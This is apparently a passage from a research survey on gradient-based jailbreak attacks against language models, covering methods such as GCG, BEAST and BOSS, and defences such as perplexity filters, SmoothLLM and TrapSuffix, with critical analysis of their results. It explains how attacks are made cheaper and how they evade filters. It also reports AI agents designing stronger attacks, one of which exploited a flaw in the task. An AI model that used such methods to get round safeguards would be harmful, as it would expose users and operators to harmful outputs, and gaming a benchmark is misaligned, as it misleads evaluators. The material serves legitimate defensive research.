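In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026), Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues ran ordinary GCG as a baseline on three small open models. They used 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and HarmBench's judge. They also tried suffixes of random tokens for comparison.

| Model | Released | GCG | Random suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
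| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2023 | 17.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 2024 | 49.4% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 2025 | 5.0% | |

The newest model resisted the attack best, but the oldest resisted it better than the model released a year after it, so release date doesn't reliably predict resistance. Ciosek and colleagues ran only 25 steps instead of 500 and shortlisted 64 tokens per position instead of 256, so the 5.0% result doesn't show that Qwen3 would withstand a full run.

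GCG may account for little of Llama 2's figure. In a separate experiment, Ciosek and colleagues excluded the requests that each model answered without any attack. Llama 2 answered 40 of the 320 (12.5%) and Qwen2.5 answered 26 (8.1%), so most of Qwen2.5's 49.4% seems to come from GCG. Meade and colleagues subtracted the success rate without a suffix to account for such answers.

Reported success rates for GCG on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters depend heavily on the setup. With a separate suffix for each request, GCG scored 56% in Zou and colleagues' tests and 17.2% in Ciosek and colleagues'. A third group, also in 2026, measured 40% with GPT-4 as the judge. The requests, the judges and at least some of the search settings differed, so we can't use these figures to determine whether one group ran the attack better than another.

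### Before or after the request

The third group, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, asked in *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) whether the adversarial tokens have to come last. Carlini and colleagues' results had suggested they should. In their tests on the chat version of LLaMA, ARCA succeeded 61% of the time with its tokens after the question, but only 2% with them before it. On Vicuna, where the attack rarely worked, the difference was small.

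Eddoubi and colleagues ran GCG on 100 harmful requests, optimising the tokens either as a prefix or as a suffix. They then tried each set of tokens in both places. In the "either place" columns, an attack counts as successful if it worked in at least one place.

| Model | Prefix, in place | Prefix, either place | Suffix, in place | Suffix, either place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
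| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

Prefixes did better than suffixes by 15 points on Qwen2.5 but worse by 23 points on Mistral. With only 100 requests per model, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

Eddoubi and colleagues conclude that testing a single position underestimates the risk. Some of the increase in the "either place" columns comes from having a second try, but position clearly matters when suffixes are transferred to Vicuna. Suffixes made on Llama 2 worked on 24% of requests when they stayed at the end, and on 73% when success in either place counted. Moving them to the front must therefore have worked on at least 49% of requests, at least twice as often as leaving them at the end.

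That may be due more to Vicuna than to the suffixes. Prefixes made on each of the other four models fooled it at nearly the same rate, between 48% and 54%. If the specific tokens mattered much, we would expect the source model to make more of a difference. Vicuna may just be easy to fool with strange text in front of a request. A test with random prefixes could check this.

The position of the adversarial tokens also affects how researchers explain these attacks. Earlier work had linked a suffix's success to attention, the weight a model gives each previous token when it computes the next one. Eddoubi and colleagues found that successful suffixes on Llama 2 drew a lot of attention in the later layers. With successful prefixes, most layers gave more attention to the request itself, so an attack can work without high attention to the adversarial tokens.

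## Cheaper searches against language models

A standard GCG run tests about 256,000 candidate swaps, and these tests take more than 99% of its computation. Most of the faster attacks therefore run fewer tests or reduce the computation each one needs. Some replace GCG's search, and one recent method speeds up the gradient calculation instead.

### Screening swaps with a smaller model

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, use a second, much smaller language model to screen the swaps. At each step of GCG, the attacker does the following:

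1. Run the small model on every candidate swap, and the target model on only a small random sample of them.
2. Compare how the two models rank the swaps in the sample.
3. Shortlist the swaps that the small model rates best, and run the target model on those. The better the two rankings agree, the shorter the list can be.

Suppose the attacker has 512 swaps to test on a target model with 7 billion parameters, and the small model has 0.5 billion. With 32 swaps in the sample and 32 on the shortlist, the target model runs 64 times instead of 512. The small model's 512 runs take as much computation as about 37 runs of the target, so total computation falls by about four-fifths. If the two models ranked the sample very differently, the shortlist would have to be longer and the reduction would be smaller.

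### Getting more out of each step

Other variants run the same number of tests but are meant to make more progress with them. MAC (2024) uses momentum, a technique from image attacks, to shortlist swaps by a running average of past gradients.

I-GCG, from *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024), can accept several swaps in one step. It takes the best single swaps in the batch, combines them one after another, and tests each combination. In the earlier example with six swaps, C lowered the loss from 3.0 to 2.1 and D, at the other position, lowered it to 2.7. I-GCG would also test C and D together. If the pair has a loss of 1.8, one extra forward pass has saved a step. If the pair has a higher loss than C alone, the attacker keeps C.

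Faster-GCG (2024) addresses two sources of waste in how GCG chooses which swaps to test. First, GCG draws swaps uniformly from each shortlist, so it tests the lowest-ranked token as often as the highest. Second, it accepts the best swap in a batch even when the loss rises, so it can return to a suffix it has already left and test the same swaps again. Faster-GCG is also designed to make the gradient's estimates more accurate.

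Mask-GCG (2025) shortens the suffix by learning a weight for every position, pushing the weights of unimportant positions towards zero, and removing those tokens. Removing five of 20 tokens reduces the number of possible swaps from 5,120 to 3,840. Each forward pass takes only slightly less compute, because the request and the target text stay the same length.

### Several short searches

*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps each GCG step unchanged but divides the steps among several searches. Its method, BOSS, runs ten searches of 30 steps each from the same starting suffix, with different random draws. It picks four of the ten results, continues each for 50 steps, and chooses the final suffix from all fourteen results. The total is 500 steps, the same as one standard GCG run.

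Which suffixes the search continues matters because each suffix has to work on many requests, and one with a low average loss can still fail completely on a few of them. Suppose one suffix has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 4.0 on four requests, and another has a loss of 1.2 on all of them. The first has the lower average, 1.1, but on the worse half of the requests it averages 2.1 and the second averages 1.2. BOSS first discards suffixes that bring too few requests below a loss threshold, then ranks the rest by a weighted sum of the overall average loss and the average over the worse half.

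On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, BOSS raised GCG's success rate from 43.7% to 78.7%. Using the new ranking only to pick the four suffixes gave 55.0%, and using it only for the final choice gave 65.2%, so better selection accounts for much of the gain. Xiao and colleagues also varied the number of initial searches while keeping the total at 500 steps. Several searches generally did better than one, and around ten did best.

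On an RTX 3090 graphics card, BOSS also cut GCG's search time from 471 to 195 minutes. This speedup is harder to explain, since both searches take 500 steps and test 128 swaps per step. Xiao and colleagues credit the staged search, but rearranging the same steps shouldn't make them faster. Running several short searches at once might use the processor better, though the paper doesn't mention this. The paper also seems unfinished in places, as the caption of one results table describes its standard deviations as placeholders.

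The same experiments cast some doubt on I-GCG. Without BOSS, it succeeded on only 29.8% of requests on Llama 2, a lower rate than ordinary GCG, the method it was meant to improve.

### Mixtures of tokens

In 2024, Simon Geisler and co-workers adapted projected gradient descent to language models. In their attack, each position in the suffix holds a mixture of tokens, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The attacker moves all the weights a little along the gradient, then projects them back to the nearest valid mixture.

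Suppose the vocabulary is *good*, *fine*, *dull* and *film*, and a gradient step leaves one position with the weights (−0.1, 0.6, 0.5, 0). They add up to 1.0, but one is negative. The nearest valid mixture is (0, 0.55, 0.45, 0). At the end, the attacker has to replace the mixture with the token that has the largest weight, *fine*. This can undo much of the progress if the weights are still this evenly spread, so such attacks also push each mixture towards a single token during the search.

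This removes the need to test hundreds of swaps. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, plus another forward pass to check the rounded text. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, a step is equivalent to four forward passes, while a GCG step with 512 candidates is equivalent to 515. The attacker can thus take more than 100 small steps with the computation needed for one GCG step.

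### Building the suffix token by token

*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEAST, a beam search that uses no gradients and writes the suffix from left to right. At each step, it extends each of $k$ partial suffixes with $k$ tokens drawn from the model's predictions, scores the $k^2$ results by how probable they make the target text, and keeps the best $k$.

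With $k$ = 15, a 20-token suffix takes about 4,600 forward passes, less than 2% of a standard GCG run. BEAST's suffixes are also more readable than GCG's because it samples tokens to which the model assigns high probability. However, BEAST can't change earlier tokens.

Sadasivan and colleagues gave BEAST and GCG one or two minutes per request on a single RTX A6000. The table shows success rates on 100 harmful requests for four of the seven models they tested:

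| Model | No attack | BEAST, 1 min | GCG, 1 min | BEAST, 2 min | GCG, 2 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 7% | 89% | 58% | 96% | 92% |
| Vicuna 13B | 1% | 82% | 26% | 93% | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 43% | 83% | 72% | 87% | 82% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 9% | 1% | 12% | 7% |

The other three models complied with at least 93% of the requests without any attack, so they reveal little about either method.

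BEAST's lead depends heavily on the time limit. On Vicuna 7B, it shrank from 31 percentage points to 4 when both attacks ran for two minutes instead of one. Sadasivan and colleagues describe BEAST as 25 to 65 times faster than other optimisation-based attacks, and contrast its one-minute runs with a gradient-based method that took over an hour to reach a 70% success rate. That method appears to be AutoDAN-2, which also optimises for readable text, rather than GCG, which reached 92% in two minutes.

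On Vicuna 7B, the attacker can trade success rate for speed by changing $k$. The fastest setting took 10 seconds and succeeded 66% of the time, while the slowest took 2.65 minutes and succeeded 98% of the time.

### Predicting the gradient

Ciosek and colleagues try to do without the backward pass. While a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. They use the hidden state $h(x)$ to predict the input gradient with a linear formula:

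$$\nabla_x S(x) \approx A\,h(x) + b.$$

Here $S$ is the model's score for the target output, and $A$ and $b$ are numbers learned beforehand. Ciosek and colleagues learn them by running ordinary forward and backward passes on training prompts and slightly altered versions of those prompts. They record each hidden state with its true gradient, scale the gradients to length 1, and fit the formula by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.

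The attacker then runs the model only as far as the layer that produces $h$, applies the formula, and takes a sign step. This skips the rest of the forward pass and the whole backward pass.

Their theoretical argument concerns an idealised network of infinite width. There the hidden state $H$ and the gradient $G$ jointly follow a normal distribution, so the best prediction of one from the other is linear:

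$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid H] = μ_G + Σ_{GH}Σ_{HH}^{-1}(H - μ_H).$$

The μ terms are averages, $Σ_{GH}$ is the covariance of the gradient with the hidden state, and $Σ_{HH}$ is the covariance of the hidden state with itself. For example, suppose the gradient and hidden state are single numbers with averages of 0.5 and 2, their covariance is 0.6, and the hidden state's variance is 1.2. A hidden state of 4 then gives a predicted gradient of 0.5 + (0.6/1.2) × (4 − 2) = 1.5.

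Even in this ideal case, the formula gives the average gradient for a hidden state, which may differ from the true gradient. It also requires the averages and covariances to be the same for every input, which Ciosek and colleagues prove only for a special kind of embedding. For real models, they can guarantee only that no other linear formula has a smaller average squared error.

The predictions are rough. In one test on Qwen2.5-3B, the predicted gradient had the right sign for 61% of coordinates, compared with 50% for guessing. If all coordinates mattered equally, a sign step with 61% of its signs right would achieve 61 − 39 = 22% of the gain predicted for an exact step.

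#### Attacks on embeddings

Ciosek and colleagues first used the method to move a prompt's embeddings freely. Nobody can type the result as text, but such attacks are useful for testing a model whose weights are available or for producing training data. These are the results on Qwen3-4B for requests from HarmBench that the model refused without an attack:

| Attack | Gradient | Success rate | Examples per second | Successes per second |
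|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | Exact | 12.6% | 5.1 | 0.65 |
| One sign step | Predicted | 6.8% | 60.5 | 4.11 |
| PGD, 2 steps | Exact | 16.5% | 2.6 | 0.42 |
| PGD, 2 steps | Predicted | 6.5% | 30.8 | 2.00 |
| PGD, 10 steps | Exact | 35.6% | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| PGD, 10 steps | Predicted | 3.9% | 6.3 | 0.25 |

Predicting the gradient instead of computing it exactly makes the single sign step about half as successful but twelve times as fast, so the attack succeeds more than six times as often per second. Taking more steps doesn't help when gradients are predicted, probably because the errors add up. Ten steps then succeed less often than one, whereas with exact gradients they succeed almost three times as often as one.

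Successes per second is a sensible measure only if the attacker has plenty of prompts. Given 1,000 requests, the exact sign step would find about 126 successes in 196 seconds, and the predicted step would find 68 in 17 seconds. Running the predicted attack again on the same requests would find the same 68. An attacker who wants to know which of those requests they can make the model answer would do better with ten exact steps, which would find 356 in just over half an hour.

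Training the predictor also takes time, between 159 and 260 seconds on Qwen2.5-3B. Each predicted gradient then saved about 0.12 seconds, so an attacker would have to attack between 1,280 and 2,113 examples to recover the training time. HarmBench's test set has only 320 requests. Adversarial training needs far more examples than that, but it keeps changing the model's weights, and Ciosek and colleagues warn that a changed model may need a new predictor.

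Results were worse on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. All six attacks with predicted gradients scored 0% on both Qwen3-4B and Llama 2, while ten exact steps scored 30% and 26%, respectively. These figures are rough because each model was tested on 50 requests, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

A more accurate prediction of the gradient may not make a better attack. On Qwen2.5-3B, Ciosek and colleagues compared predictors trained on HarmBench and on JailbreakBench, using a single step with an L2 budget. On HarmBench's requests, the JailbreakBench predictor matched the true gradient less well than the HarmBench predictor, but it succeeded 20.7% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the HarmBench predictor and 6.1% for the exact gradient. The exact gradient raises the target's score as fast as possible at the starting point, so its poor result suggests that this score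 only weakly indicates whether the model will comply.

#### Suffix search

GCG can also use predicted gradients, and it tolerates errors better because the prediction only affects which swaps make the shortlist. The attacker still runs the model to find their true losses. On HarmBench, replacing the exact gradient with a predicted one changed GCG's success rate by at most 2.2 points on all three models, which is within the margin of error.

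The gain in speed was smaller because the attack still has to test candidates. On A100 processors, it handled 1.5 to 3 times as many requests per second as GCG and, where GCG worked at all, had 2 to 2.4 times as many successes.

Even this is much more than the backward pass's tiny share of the arithmetic would suggest. For a threefold speed-up, the backward pass would have to take two-thirds of the running time, so someone who only counted operations would conclude that predicting gradients is hardly worthwhile.

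### Why published speed-ups aren't comparable

Every speed-up is relative to a baseline, and the baselines differ enormously even when they have the same name. These are the times that three groups report or allow for GCG:

| Test | Processor | Task for GCG | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | RTX 3090 | One suffix for 20 requests, 500 steps | 471 minutes |
| Sadasivan and colleagues | RTX A6000 | One suffix per request, cut off at a time limit | 1 or 2 minutes |
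| Ciosek and colleagues | A100 | One suffix per request, 25 steps | About 5 to 10 seconds |

A method that halves the first of these times has little in common with one that halves the last. The first method might be better at sharing a suffix among requests, while the second might only save some overhead in a short run. We also can't multiply the methods' speed-ups to get their combined speed-up. For example, probe sampling reduces the time GCG spends on candidates, so the gradient takes a larger share of the remaining time, and predicting the gradient would then save proportionally more.

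Part of a new method's improvement may also come from tuning, because researchers usually tune their own method and run the older one with its default settings.

### Thirty-three attacks on one budget

*Claudini* (2026) compares 33 published methods on a task that removes most of these differences. The attack must make a model write ten randomly chosen tokens, and the model's only input, apart from its usual chat formatting, is a 15-token suffix. Each method can use $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this allows at most about 286,000 forward passes on 25 tokens, slightly more than in a standard GCG run.

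Because random targets have no meaning, an attack can't succeed by making the model more agreeable, and a first word such as "Sure" doesn't make the rest of the target likely. *Claudini* also removes most refusal-specific parts of the attacks, so the test measures only how well each method lowers the token-forcing loss.

The table shows the average loss on new targets across five models, where lower is better. The right-hand column gives the loss after an automatic search for better settings, with 100 trials per method. An empty cell means there is no tuned result.

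| Method | Default settings | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Best published method | 3.23 | 2.51 |
| Momentum (MAC) | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| Several swaps per step (from I-GCG) | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| Probe sampling | 4.10 | |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| Mixtures of tokens (Geisler) | 4.44 | |
| Mask-GCG | 5.62 | 5.18 |
| BEAST | 13.58 | |

The two figures in the first row come from versions of an attack by Qizhang Li and co-workers that changes how gradients flow back through the model. It shares the name I-GCG with another attack.

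Tuning GCG lowered its loss more than momentum, combined swaps or probe sampling did at their default settings, and brought it almost level with the best untuned method. A paper that compares a tuned new attack with untuned GCG could therefore report an advantage of this size without improving the algorithm. Momentum still looks like a real improvement, because it also beat GCG when both were tuned.

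Some methods rank low because the task doesn't suit them. Mask-GCG had to keep all 15 tokens, so it couldn't save anything by removing them, and its poor average comes entirely from one model, Gemma 7B. BEAST does well when fluent text found in a minute is enough to change a model's response, but fluent text seems to be a poor way to make a model output ten random tokens. Faster-GCG also finished far behind GCG. *Claudini* cautions that a low rank here does not mean a method is weak on the task it was designed for.

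#### Attacks designed by AI agents

In a second experiment, AI agents tried to design better methods. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had access to the code and results of all 33 methods. In each of 100 rounds, it wrote a new variant, tested it and looked at the result. Its best variant reached a loss of 0.12 on Qwen2.5-7B with the targets used during development, compared with 1.41 for the best tuned method.

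That headline figure overstates the general improvement. On new targets, the best two variants averaged a loss of 1.85 across the five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method. If these losses are averages per token, as seems likely from their size, the typical probability of each target token rose from about 8% to 16%, which is still too low for the model to write all ten tokens often.

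The gains were also uneven. On Llama 3 8B, which the agent had not used, one of the two variants had a loss of 0.40, compared with 2.01 for the best tuned method. On Llama 2 7B, which the agent had used for 44 of its rounds, the two variants had losses of 4.17 and 4.49, higher than both untuned GCG (4.15) and tuned GCG (3.05).

Most of the progress came from recombining known parts. The agent's first big improvement combined the gradient changes from Li and co-workers' attack with ADC, a 2024 method that starts with mixtures of tokens and gradually makes them sparser. To produce its best variant, the agent merged this combination with another version of ADC and then adjusted the settings dozens of times. The few new ideas were mostly ways to get a stalled search improving again, such as replacing some tokens at random.

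The agents did much worse without the library of earlier methods. When the Claude agent started from GCG alone, its best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12, even though it found probe sampling on the internet and downloaded a small model to use with it. For an agent built on GPT-5.5, the best loss was 6.03 without the library and 1.06 with it.

The GPT-5.5 agent also found a flaw in the task. The suffix is longer than the target, so an attacker can start the search with the target already in the suffix, and the model is then likely to repeat it. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets without any improvement to the search method. *Claudini* leaves that variant out of the main comparison. None of the other agents found the trick, so the losses in the table are far from the lowest possible.

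### Discounting slow successes

An equal budget makes attacks comparable, but a success rate still ignores how quickly each success came. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a score that falls with the number of steps:

$$Z = \max\left\{0,\ S - c\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2\right\}.$$

$S$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $K$ is the number of steps after the first, $N$ is the most the attack may take, and $c$ sets the penalty. They use $c$ = 0.2, so a success halfway through the allowed steps scores 0.95 and one at the end scores 0.80. The final score is the average over all requests.

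GCG was compared with two attacks that reword the request, PAIR and PAP. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly in response to the target's answers. PAP rewrites it once, so its score never changes.

| Model | GCG | GCG, discounted | PAIR | PAIR, discounted | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 54.0% | 45.3% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% | 39.0% | 31.0% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
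| Zephyr 7B | 53.0% | 45.1% | 60.0% | 48.0% | 60.8% |

The discount puts PAIR behind PAP on Vicuna and Mistral. Both gaps are far too small to mean much with about 100 requests, and on Mistral PAIR would still be ahead if the penalty $c$ were 0.19 instead of 0.2.

PAIR's score falls by exactly a fifth on every model, which is the largest discount possible. This would happen if every success counted as using all 20 rounds, and Menon and Cheng report that PAIR used its full budget in their tests. For GCG, they count steps only up to the suffix with the lowest loss. So the two discounts measure different things, and PAIR's score might fall less if it stopped at its first success.

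The formula also divides by each attack's own budget. GCG had 250 steps and PAIR had 20, so success at the last step gets the same 0.2 discount for both. Doubling an attack's budget without changing when it succeeds would cut its discount to a quarter of its size, so a larger budget can easily improve the score without reducing the computation the attack needs.

Menon and Cheng justify the discount by arguing that every call to the target gives its operator another chance to notice the attack. This argument fits PAIR, which must query the target. A GCG attacker who has the weights can run the whole search on a private copy and send the deployed system a single prompt. The real burden for such an attacker is computation, but the formula counts a GCG step, which involves hundreds of forward passes, as one call.

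## Language models with defences

In most of the tests so far, the language model's only protection was its own training. Developers can also reject suspicious prompts, alter prompts before the model reads them, or train the model further so that an adversarial suffix is harder to find. Each of these defences can make GCG fail, but GCG also often fails against models with no added defence, so its failure alone does not show that a defence works.

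### Perplexity filters

GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish, and a language model can measure how unlikely a text is. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of its tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

Suppose a text has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of this, 4, so the uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens each time. If every token had a probability of 1/10,000, the perplexity would be 10,000.

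A perplexity filter rejects any prompt above a threshold, which should catch most GCG suffixes.

Neel Jain and co-workers tested such filters on five open models in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' set of harmful requests, so every request without a suffix passed. A second version checked the prompt in stretches of 10 tokens, since a short burst of gibberish has less effect on the average perplexity of a long text. The filters caught every GCG prompt except 1% of those for ChatGLM, which passed the basic version.

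The filters also flagged harmless prompts. On prompts from AlpacaEval, which tests how well chat models follow instructions, the basic filter flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16.2% with Guanaco. If 100 of every 100,000 prompts were attacks, a filter that caught all of them with an 8.9% false-alarm rate would also flag about 8,900 harmless prompts, so only about 1% of the flagged prompts would be attacks.

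Jain and colleagues conclude that discarding so many ordinary prompts would be unacceptable, but a filter could still flag prompts for further checks. Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas (2023) tried to reduce false alarms by training a classifier on a prompt's length as well as its perplexity.

An attacker who knows about the filter can search for suffixes that make the model comply and also have low perplexity. GCG did this badly in Jain and colleagues' tests. Once 20% of its suffixes passed the windowed filter, they were no more effective than the plain request. The researchers would have expected an attacker working on images to meet both goals easily. They left open whether the filter was strong or the text search was weak.

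Much of the filter's success seems to have come from the attacks' weak search. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a greedy attack that produces more natural text. Perplexity filters flagged this text less often than text from other methods, with the threshold set using harmless prompts written by people.

*Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) reports a similar result for attacks with the harmless goal of making a model write far too much. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of 735 real user prompts caught every attack prompt from a random search but missed a third of the more natural ones.

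Attacks that rely on meaning instead of strange tokens can escape such filters entirely. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity detector on 3,000 records of these attacks, 346 of them successful, and it flagged none at any of the five thresholds tested. The paper doesn't call this a design failure, because the detector was built for a different kind of attack.

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) proposes detecting fluent suffixes by tracking changes in entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, along the prompt. Its benchmark has 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts for each model. Attacks are far rarer in real traffic, so a much larger share of flagged prompts would be false alarms.

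### Altering the prompt

SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and co-workers introduced in 2023, defends a model without trying to recognise attacks. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then returns a response that agrees with the majority on whether to comply. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) used six copies and changed 10% of the characters.

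Optimised suffixes are fragile because GCG tests each one only as an exact sequence of tokens and doesn't select for suffixes that would still work with a typing error. A changed character can turn a token into a different one or split it into several. If a suffix has 100 characters and each has a 10% chance of changing, the chance that none changes is less than 0.003%. A request in ordinary language usually keeps its meaning despite a few wrong letters.

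Voting strengthens the effect. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of working on each altered copy, independently of the others. It then has only a 1.7% chance of working on at least four of six copies. But if its chance on each copy is 80%, its chance of working on at least four rises to 90%. The vote therefore protects the model only when the changes stop the attack on most copies.

*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested SmoothLLM and a perplexity filter as baselines for its own defence. The table shows success rates on 100 harmful requests for GCG and for AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm and aims for readable prompts.

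| Model | Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GCG | 28% | 4% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | GCG | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| Vicuna 13B | GCG | 71% | 9% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AutoDAN | 61% | 61% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | AutoDAN | 29% | 29% | 7% |
| Vicuna 13B | AutoDAN | 49% | 49% | 46% |

Both defences worked well against GCG. The filter did nothing against AutoDAN, and SmoothLLM helped much only on Llama 3.

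SmoothLLM makes ordinary users wait longer than the filter does, because the model has to answer every copy of a prompt. With six copies, this added an average of 39 seconds in Du and colleagues' tests, compared with 0.09 seconds for the filter. SmoothLLM also adds errors to innocent prompts. Each copy of a 200-character question would have about 20 wrong characters, which may do little harm to a question about history but could ruin a line of code.

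Another option is to have a second language model paraphrase the prompt. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of an ordinary request but doesn't reproduce an adversarial suffix token for token. Jain and colleagues found that this works well in most settings but can make the answers worse. They suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector has flagged, so that a false alarm leads to a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal.

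### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the standard defence for image classifiers, where making a training example can take only one to five gradients. Jain and colleagues estimate that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. A standard GCG run tests about 256,000 token swaps, so 1,000 fresh suffixes would take 256 million forward passes, and the suffixes would go out of date as the model's weights changed.

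There are two main ways to reduce this computation. One is R2D2, which HarmBench introduced in 2024. It trains a model on GCG suffixes, but instead of starting each search afresh, it keeps a pool of suffixes and improves some of them by a few steps at a time as training proceeds. This still takes a lot of computation, because every GCG step tests hundreds of swaps. The resulting model resisted GCG well, but the gain was smaller against attacks that differed more from GCG.

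Sophie Xhonneux and co-workers (2024) instead trained on attacks that change the prompt's embeddings freely. Each step of such an attack takes one forward and one backward pass, with no candidates to test. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, ten steps are equivalent to 30 forward passes. A full GCG run is equivalent to about 257,500, more than 8,000 times as many.

The training examples then don't correspond to any text a user could type. In HotFlip's tests, training on shifted embeddings had helped much less than training on real altered text, but Xhonneux and co-workers found that their models' robustness carried over to attacks made of real tokens. This makes sense if embedding attacks are stronger than token attacks, since they can reach the points between tokens as well as the tokens themselves. But an attack limited to small moves can't reach most token swaps, so the transfer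 has to be tested.

The amount of computation used for adversarial training matters because attackers can also increase theirs. Nikolaus Howe and co-workers (2024) compared the two in models spanning three orders of magnitude in size. Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently more robust. More attack computation steadily raised the success rate, even against adversarially trained models. When the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much as before to keep the same success rate, so the attacker had the advantage at the sizes tested. Adversarial training became more effective as models grew, and extrapolating this trend suggests that the defender might eventually gain the advantage.

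### Setting traps for the search

TrapSuffix targets the search for adversarial suffixes. Du and colleagues choose 100 rare text patterns, which they call trap suffixes, and fine-tune the model so that it draws the search towards them. A trap can be as short as one token. The fine-tuning uses LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

The training objective has four parts besides a term that preserves ordinary performance. One makes a suffix with a trap look better to the attacker than a similar suffix without one. If $S$ is a random suffix and $S'$ is the same suffix with a trap put in, the penalty is

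$$\max\{0,\ L(S') - L(S) + 0.42\},$$

where $L$ is the token-forcing loss. If $S$ has a loss of 2.0 and $S'$ has 1.8, the penalty is 0.22. It disappears once the loss of $S'$ is at most 1.58.

Another part raises the loss of suffixes that contain traps, so that they look better than their neighbours but still don't produce the harmful answer. Both parts can be satisfied only if suffixes without traps have an even higher loss.

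The remaining two parts target features of the attacks. One trains the model so that the trap's gradient entry is at least 0.19 below any other token's, which puts the trap at the top of GCG's shortlist. The other trains the model to give a harmless answer without refusing when a trap is present, so an attack that treats the absence of a refusal phrase as success stops too early.

GCG normally corrects for a misleading gradient by testing each swap, but TrapSuffix also changes the true loss, so a trap may still look like the best swap after testing.

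#### The 0% result

Du and colleagues tested whether a longer search would help, using GCG on Qwen2.5 7B. They assumed that the attacker knew all the traps.

| Steps | Average loss | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.19 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1.07 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 0.95 | 0% |

The loss kept falling, but the attack never succeeded. In a separate test on 25 requests, the attacker had to avoid between 20% and 100% of the traps. The success rate was 0% each time, even when none of the final suffixes contained a trap. The defence must therefore do more than lure the search towards a few tokens. However, no successes in 25 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 11%.

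The long runs may also have been smaller than their step count suggests. Du and colleagues' standard setting for GCG tests 64 swaps per step, while Zou and colleagues tested 512. If the long runs kept this setting, their 4,000 steps tested 256,000 swaps, as many as Zou and colleagues tested in 500 steps. Even without a defence, GCG had succeeded on only 28% of requests on this model, so it was not a strong attack there.

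Another limitation is that the harmful requests used to train the defence and the 100 requests in the main test all came from JailbreakBench. The results may be worse on requests that the model did not see during training.

#### What counts as a success

In the main test, Du and colleagues ran five attacks on three models. They report an average success rate of 1% with the defence and 53% without it. The abstract gives the first figure as "below 0.01%", apparently because someone mistook the proportion 0.01 for a percentage.

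This rate counts an attack as a failure if the model gave the harmful answer but the suffix contained a trap, because the defender could then trace the attack. Of the 1,500 attempts, 124 produced harmful answers, and the defence could trace 109 of them. If every harmful answer counted as a success, the rate would be about 8%. One attack, designed to produce suffixes that transfer between models, produced 91 of the harmful answers but scored 0% because all 91 suffixes contained a trap. For GCG, the defence traced four of nine successes.

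Tracing might help an operator find an attacker afterwards, but it can't stop the answer unless the operator checks for traps before sending it. That check would also raise false alarms. On Vicuna, about a tenth or more of ordinary instruction texts contained some trap material, and any amount counted because the threshold was zero.

The defence needs only about 10 to 50 MB of extra memory, depending on the model, and checking for traps takes a fraction of a millisecond. Its effect on ordinary performance varied by model. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.7 points for Llama 3, 1.5 for Qwen2.5 and 4.2 for Vicuna.

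### What does a failed attack prove?

TrapSuffix is designed to mislead the search for adversarial suffixes against a language model, much as gradient masking misleads attacks on an image classifier. If a search still fails after eight times the usual number of steps, there may be no working suffix, or the search may be missing those that exist.

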